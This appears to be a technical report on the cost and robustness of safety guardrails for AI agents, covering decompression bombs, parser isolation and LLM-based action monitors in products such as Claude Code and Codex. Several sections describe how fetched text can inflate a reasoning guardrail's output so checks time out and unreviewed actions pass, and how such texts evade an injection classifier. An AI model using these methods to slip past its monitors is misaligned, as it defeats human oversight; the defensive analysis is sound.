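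One urllib3 flaw let a server apply any number of compression steps to a response. urllib3 now accepts at most five, but five DEFLATE steps could still, in theory, expand a response by a factor of 1,032⁵, about 10¹⁵. The other flaw affected programs that read a response in small portions to save memory. If a program requested 256 bytes, urllib3 might still unpack a small amount of highly compressed data completely and keep the rest in memory. Since version 2.6.0, it unpacks only as much as the program requests.

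This fix was also incomplete. When a server redirected a request, urllib3 still unpacked the whole body of the redirect message, which nobody was going to read. According to GitLab's *CVE-2026-21441* (2026), this happened before the program had read anything, so its read limits had no effect. Version 2.6.3 fixed the problem in January. In May, GitLab's *CVE-2026-44432* (2026) described two further cases, one of which occurred on the second read of a response compressed with Brotli. Version 2.7.0 fixed both.

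### Isolating the parser

Updating these libraries is necessary, but the repeated fixes suggest that a service should also be able to keep running when another flaw is found. Apache Tika calls process isolation "the primary defense". Tika can parse each document in a separate process, so a file that exhausts memory or causes an endless loop stops that process and leaves the application running.

Developers have to choose this arrangement. Apache Tika's *Security* explains that a program can also call a parser directly, so that both share the same memory. The project does not treat denial of service in that setup as a security flaw and leaves protection to the caller. An operator who watches only vulnerability lists might therefore never hear of a document that crashes Tika this way. Even with isolation, Apache Tika's *Security Model* advises assuming that a hostile file may take over the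 parsing process, and giving that process few permissions and no unnecessary network access.

The application also has to handle documents that the parser did not finish. When Tika's bomb check stops the parsing of a file in CoreMedia's software, the software extracts no text and logs a warning. A chatbot guardrail would pass this empty text. That is harmless if the language model receives the same empty text, but some applications send the original file to the model's provider. The provider unpacks it with different software, so the model may receive text that the guardrail never checked. It is safer to extract the text once, give the same copy to the guardrail and the model, and tell the user when extraction fails.

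## Guardrails that are themselves language models

For the scanners described so far, the amount of work depends on the input and the rules. Many newer guardrails are language models, and the ones that need the most computation write out an analysis before giving a verdict. Their work also depends on how much they write, which the text they are checking can influence.

### Three kinds of guardrail

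The simplest guardrails apply fixed rules, such as a list of commands that an agent may not run. A classifier reads a limited amount of text and returns a score or a label, using about the same amount of computation for any text of a given length. A reasoning guardrail generates its analysis one token at a time, and each token requires another pass through the model.

*Benchmarking Jailbreak Guardrails for Embodied Agents* (2026) measured how much time several guardrails add to one harmless task by an agent in a simulated physical environment:

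| Guardrail | How it decides | Time per task |
|---|---|---|
| AgentSpec | fixed rules | 0.00 seconds |
| Llama Guard and EM-BGuard | one call to a fine-tuned model per check | 0.12–0.60 seconds |
| RoboGuard | a language model adapts the rules to each scene | 7.59 seconds |
| MADRA | several agents debate each instruction | 9.72 seconds |
| RoboSafe | a language model reasons about every small action | 22.81 seconds |

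Reasoning slows a guardrail even in a single call. *A Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning Framework for LLM Guardrails* (2026) reports an average of 0.664 seconds per prompt with reasoning and 0.067 seconds without. In *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026), a reasoning guardrail generated about 238 tokens per verdict and took about 10 seconds, while one that returned only a label took 0.068 seconds.

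It is unclear whether the extra time improves accuracy. The label-only guardrail was more accurate on text written by models, though it did worse on images. *Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?* (2026) found that a small classifier limited to a few hundred tokens of input matched a much larger reasoning guardrail. Regenerating the reasoning almost never changed the verdict. The study acknowledges that current tests may be too easy to show a benefit from reasoning.

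### The worst case in money and time

The most that checking one action can cost is

*C* × (*I* × *a* + *O* × *b*),

where *C* is the number of checks per action, *I* and *O* are the caps on input and output tokens, and *a* and *b* are the prices of an input and an output token.

Microsoft bills its attack detector, a classifier, in units of 1,000 characters, and a check of the maximum length uses ten units. If an agent takes 30 actions to complete a task and each one requires a check of that length, the checks cost about 11 cents in total at $0.38 per 1,000 units, the price Turbo360 gives. A hostile text can't raise this figure, because the price doesn't depend on the output.

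Language model prices vary widely, so the next table leaves *a* and *b* (in dollars per million tokens) as variables. The input cap is 4,096 tokens in each row.

| Output cap | Checks per action | Most that 30 actions can cost |
|---|---|---|
| 1 token | 1 | 0.12*a* + 0.00003*b* |
| 4,096 tokens | 3 | 0.37*a* + 0.37*b* |
| 82,000 tokens | 1 | 0.12*a* + 2.46*b* |

Output tokens usually cost several times as much as input tokens, so the output cap has the largest effect on the bill.

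A guardrail that uses few tokens can still add a long delay. *Understanding and Mitigating Cross-Session Attacks via Persistent Artifacts in Agent Skill Composition* (2026) measured a defence for coding agents that used only 4.3% of the tokens but 40.2% of the running time, or 91.5 seconds per task.

### How much the reasoning can grow

*From Shield to Target* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) showed that text an agent fetches can make a guardrail's reasoning much longer. Across eight models, guardrails wrote 13 to 63 times as many characters of reasoning for texts designed to do this as for harmless text of the same length. The researchers developed the texts on one of the eight models, and the texts also worked on the other seven.

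In a test with several cooperating agents, the slowest check took 730.8 seconds, 148 times as long as normal. The longest outputs exceeded 82,000 tokens and ended only because they reached the output cap. Averages were far lower, with output growing 12.3-fold in healthcare tasks and 1.3-fold in legal ones. An operator still has to plan for the worst case, because an attacker can reuse whichever text works best.

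Slow checks also delayed other agents. In one arrangement, four worker agents shared a guardrail that checked one item at a time. One worker's slow check cut the whole system's throughput by 23.3% and kept the others waiting for 113 to 146 seconds. One slow check would have less effect on a server that handles many checks in parallel, but enough slow checks would use up its capacity.

Zhou and colleagues write that the total time a coding agent's guardrail spends on one task could rise from 138 seconds to over 59 minutes. The higher figure appears to be an estimate, since it equals the normal time multiplied by the average growth in tokens.

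GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku date from 2024 and were already old at the time of the study, so the results are weak evidence about current models. Zhou and colleagues argue that stronger models are more vulnerable, but their own results are mixed. In their web test, checks took 27.6 times as long with GPT-4o-mini and 6.9 times as long with DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model. DeepSeek-R1 normally writes more, though, so a smaller factor can still mean a long wait.

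### The timeout experiment

Zhou and colleagues tested the obvious remedy, a time limit, on ten tasks in a test shop, such as searching for products, checking out and managing an account. A web agent did the tasks while a guardrail checked every action. The agent ran on GPT-4o-mini and, judging by the matching figures, so did the guardrail.

| Condition | Tasks completed | Guardrail time per step | Tokens per task | Timeouts |
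|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 5 of 10 | 1.28 seconds | 793 | 0 |
| Attack, no time limit | 4 of 10 | 35.28 seconds | 31,203 | 5 |
| Attack, allow after 30 seconds | 6 of 10 | 22.30 seconds | 2,409 | 17 |
| Attack, block after 30 seconds | 3 of 10 | 57.51 seconds | 5,644 | 34 |

In the last condition, the system blocked 34 of the agent's 55 actions. The researchers do not explain how the average step in that condition could take longer than the 30-second limit, or why five timeouts occurred when there was no limit.

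The agent completed six tasks under attack, more than it did normally, because the timeouts stopped the guardrail from blocking legitimate actions, as it sometimes did. The timeouts also removed the guardrail's protection. In the checkout task, ten checks timed out in 11 steps, and the agent entered payment details and submitted the order without a safety review. If the page had also contained an instruction to send the money elsewhere, the guardrail might not have stopped the agent from following it.

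Ten tasks are also too few for a reliable comparison. Five and six differ by only one task, and a gap as large as three against six would occur by chance in about 37% of such experiments if blocking and allowing were equally good and the tasks were independent. The 34 blocked actions are better evidence that failing closed stopped the agent from working.

Zhou and colleagues' conclusion that the attacker wins whichever way the guardrail fails seems too pessimistic, because the two outcomes are not equally bad. A hostile shop can always prevent a purchase, for instance by going offline, so an agent that cannot buy from it has lost little. Failing closed does more damage when the text stays in the agent's context and blocks its later work on other sites, or when the slow checks delay other agents. Both problems can be reduced without letting unchecked actions through.

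### Output budgets and short verdicts

A token budget ends the reasoning after a fixed amount of output. Zhou and colleagues found that this replaces one failure with another, because a guardrail that writes its verdict last may run out of tokens before reaching it. In the test with cooperating agents, one guardrail used up its budget and then passed malicious content it would normally have blocked.

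Budgets are still worth having. The 730.8-second check generated roughly 112 tokens a second, so a budget of 1,000 tokens would have ended it after about nine seconds. The operator can also ask the model to give its verdict before the explanation, so that a cutoff removes only part of the explanation.

ShieldAgent, a guardrail for desktop agents that was trained to be brief, resisted the attack better. It checks each action three times and normally writes about 170 tokens per check. Its output grew substantially only when the researchers forced it to continue past where it had learned to stop. The three checks then took 178.6 seconds instead of 12.4 and produced 9,284 tokens instead of 504. The study assumes that attackers cannot change a guardrail's server settings, so it is unclear whether an outsider could cause this increase. A cap of 250 tokens per check would have limited the total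 to 750.

Uber goes further and limits its guardrail's output to one token, "allow" or "block". *Persona Guardrail* (Pal, Maddireddy and colleagues, 2026) describes how the guardrail checks messages to the company's customer-facing agents and the agents' replies. Instructions and policies make up about 93% of the input and are the same for every request to an agent, so the server stores and reuses the result of processing them. At 50 checks a second on a single accelerator chip, half of the checks finished within about 25 milliseconds and 99% within 104.

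The guardrail accepts at most 4,096 tokens, including the instructions. About 2.1% of production prompts are longer, and the system rejects them before they use any time on the chip. That share is small for a customer service chat, but an agent that reads contracts or web pages would exceed the cap far more often.

The smallest model Uber tested was the fastest but approved only 49–67% of harmless requests. The model Uber chose approved 99–100% of them, but it also approved 15% of the attacks, more than any other candidate. In a later benchmark with a refined list of permitted requests, it approved 4.7% of the messages it should have blocked.

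Pal and colleagues tested only attacks by users, not attacks in text that agents fetch from elsewhere. Fetched text might still cause a guardrail limited to one token of output to give the wrong answer, but it could not make the answer longer.

Another guardrail, described in *Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction* (2026), reasons in internal numerical states and writes an explanation only on request. When it returned only a verdict, it was 133 times faster on single texts and 22.6 times faster on batches of 50 than the reasoning model that trained it.

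### A cheap first check

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has an "auto mode" in which a second model approves or blocks actions in place of the user. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, the second model first gives a single-token answer that leans towards blocking, and reasons about the action only if that answer flags it. The table gives the error rates on actions by Anthropic's employees, on risky actions that went beyond the user's request, and on artificial attempts to leak data.

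| | Harmless actions blocked (of 10,000) | Unrequested risky actions missed (of 52) | Data leaks missed (of 1,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

Only about one harmless action in 12 needs the compute-heavy stage. The reasoning removes most of the false alarms but also makes the guardrail drop some correct alarms.

A lightweight first check reduces the average computation per input but does not reduce the worst case. An attacker can write text that the first stage will flag, which should be easy when that stage is cautious, so the second stage needs its own output cap. If the second stage runs out of tokens before reaching a verdict, the system can keep the first stage's verdict of "block".

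*AdaGuard* (2026) has a similar weakness. It checks a text against a list of policies and reasons only about those it predicts will be difficult to decide. If a text makes every policy look difficult, AdaGuard reasons about them all.

As a second protection, the classifier in Claude Code receives the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the web pages and files the agent has read. Fetched text can therefore lengthen the classifier's reasoning only indirectly, by changing what the agent does. But this also means the classifier can't distinguish a job number the agent found in a search result from one it made up. A separate scanner checks fetched content for prompt injection and adds a warning if it finds any.

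Texts designed to prolong reasoning are harder to filter out. Zhou and colleagues ran their texts through a common prompt-injection classifier, which gave them a probability of less than 0.1% of being an attack.

### Checking only risky actions

An operator can also reduce the number of checks. OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, works in a sandbox that restricts which files it can change and whether it can use the network. A second model reviews an action only if it would cross those limits. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with 10,000 actions at OpenAI. Of these, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and needed no review. The reviewer, a model set to low reasoning effort, approved 713 of the other 720 and denied seven.

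Checking fewer actions uses fewer resources and makes failing closed more tolerable. In the shopping experiment, the guardrail checked every action, so a slow guardrail stopped nearly everything. If every review in OpenAI's example had timed out and blocked the action, the agent could still have carried out 93% of its actions, although the blocked actions might have been essential to the task.

Codex's reviewer receives relevant results from the agent's tools, so fetched text can reach it directly. Zhou and colleagues did not test this reviewer or Claude Code's classifier, because commercial agents do not show their guardrails' output.

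*RATION* (2026) uses a language model only to set up the access policy. Ordinary program code then enforces the policy while the agent works, so fetched text cannot prolong the checks. However, attacks designed against RATION succeeded more often than ordinary ones.

### Separate queues and quotas

Agents that share a guardrail need protection from one another's slow checks. If a guardrail can run eight checks at once and each agent may use at most two slots, an agent with two endless checks ties up only a quarter of the capacity. But if four agents read the same hostile document, they can fill all eight slots without any of them exceeding its limit. Per-agent limits therefore work best with a low cap on the guardrail's output length, which ends long checks and frees their slots.

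A quota should count tokens as well as checks. In the test with cooperating agents, a normal check produced about 700 tokens and the longest produced more than 82,000, so a quota of 100 checks an hour would allow anything from about 70,000 tokens to more than 8 million. According to Invicti, OWASP's 2026 list emphasises this kind of cost asymmetry.

Zhou and colleagues did not test separate queues or quotas, so the benefit of either here is an inference from how queues work. An agent that has used up its quota also has no verdict for its next action, so it should wait or continue with work that needs no check.

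### Caching

A guardrail can cache its processed instructions, as Uber does, or its verdicts. Caching the instructions saves work on the input but doesn't reduce the work of generating long output. Claude Code's second stage benefits from this kind of caching because its prompt differs from the first stage's only in the final instruction.

Reusing a stored verdict avoids repeating the check, but the right verdict may change. For example, sending a file to a colleague's server could be safe until the agent reads something confidential. Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* explains that Claude Code reuses its approval of a network address only until new content enters the conversation. Claude Code also stores some failures. If the conversation is too long for the classifier, Claude Code blocks the connection and doesn't repeat the check until new content arrives or the conversation is shortened.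 Without this rule, an agent that kept retrying would trigger the same failed check each time.

### What products do without a verdict

Claude Code fails closed, denying the action if the classifier's answer is unreadable or another safety system refuses the classifier's request. Anthropic's listed error messages include "Auto mode could not evaluate this action and is blocking it for safety".

Codex distinguishes a timeout from a denial. OpenAI's *Auto-review* says Codex tells the agent that a timeout alone does not prove the action unsafe. The document does not say whether the action then runs. Codex stops the agent's current turn after three denials in a row, or ten in the last 50 reviews. This prevents an agent from running up costs by repeating the same request.

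Gateways to classifiers have similar settings. API7's gateway, for example, blocks a request by default if Microsoft's scanner fails or times out.

Some systems ask a person when the guardrail cannot decide. Claude Code does so after three blocked actions in a row or 20 in total, if a user is present. But people are unreliable reviewers of routine requests. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a test in which 1,053 paid testers each saw one clearly dangerous command among ordinary ones. The testers stopped it 13.6% of the time, while auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. They stopped about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

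Anthropic was evaluating its own product, and the testers may have been less careful than usual because they were not working on their own code. Even so, an attacker who can cause many timeouts could wear a reviewer down before attempting anything harmful. It is safer to ask the reviewer only about the few actions that could do serious damage, and to say that the automatic check did not finish.
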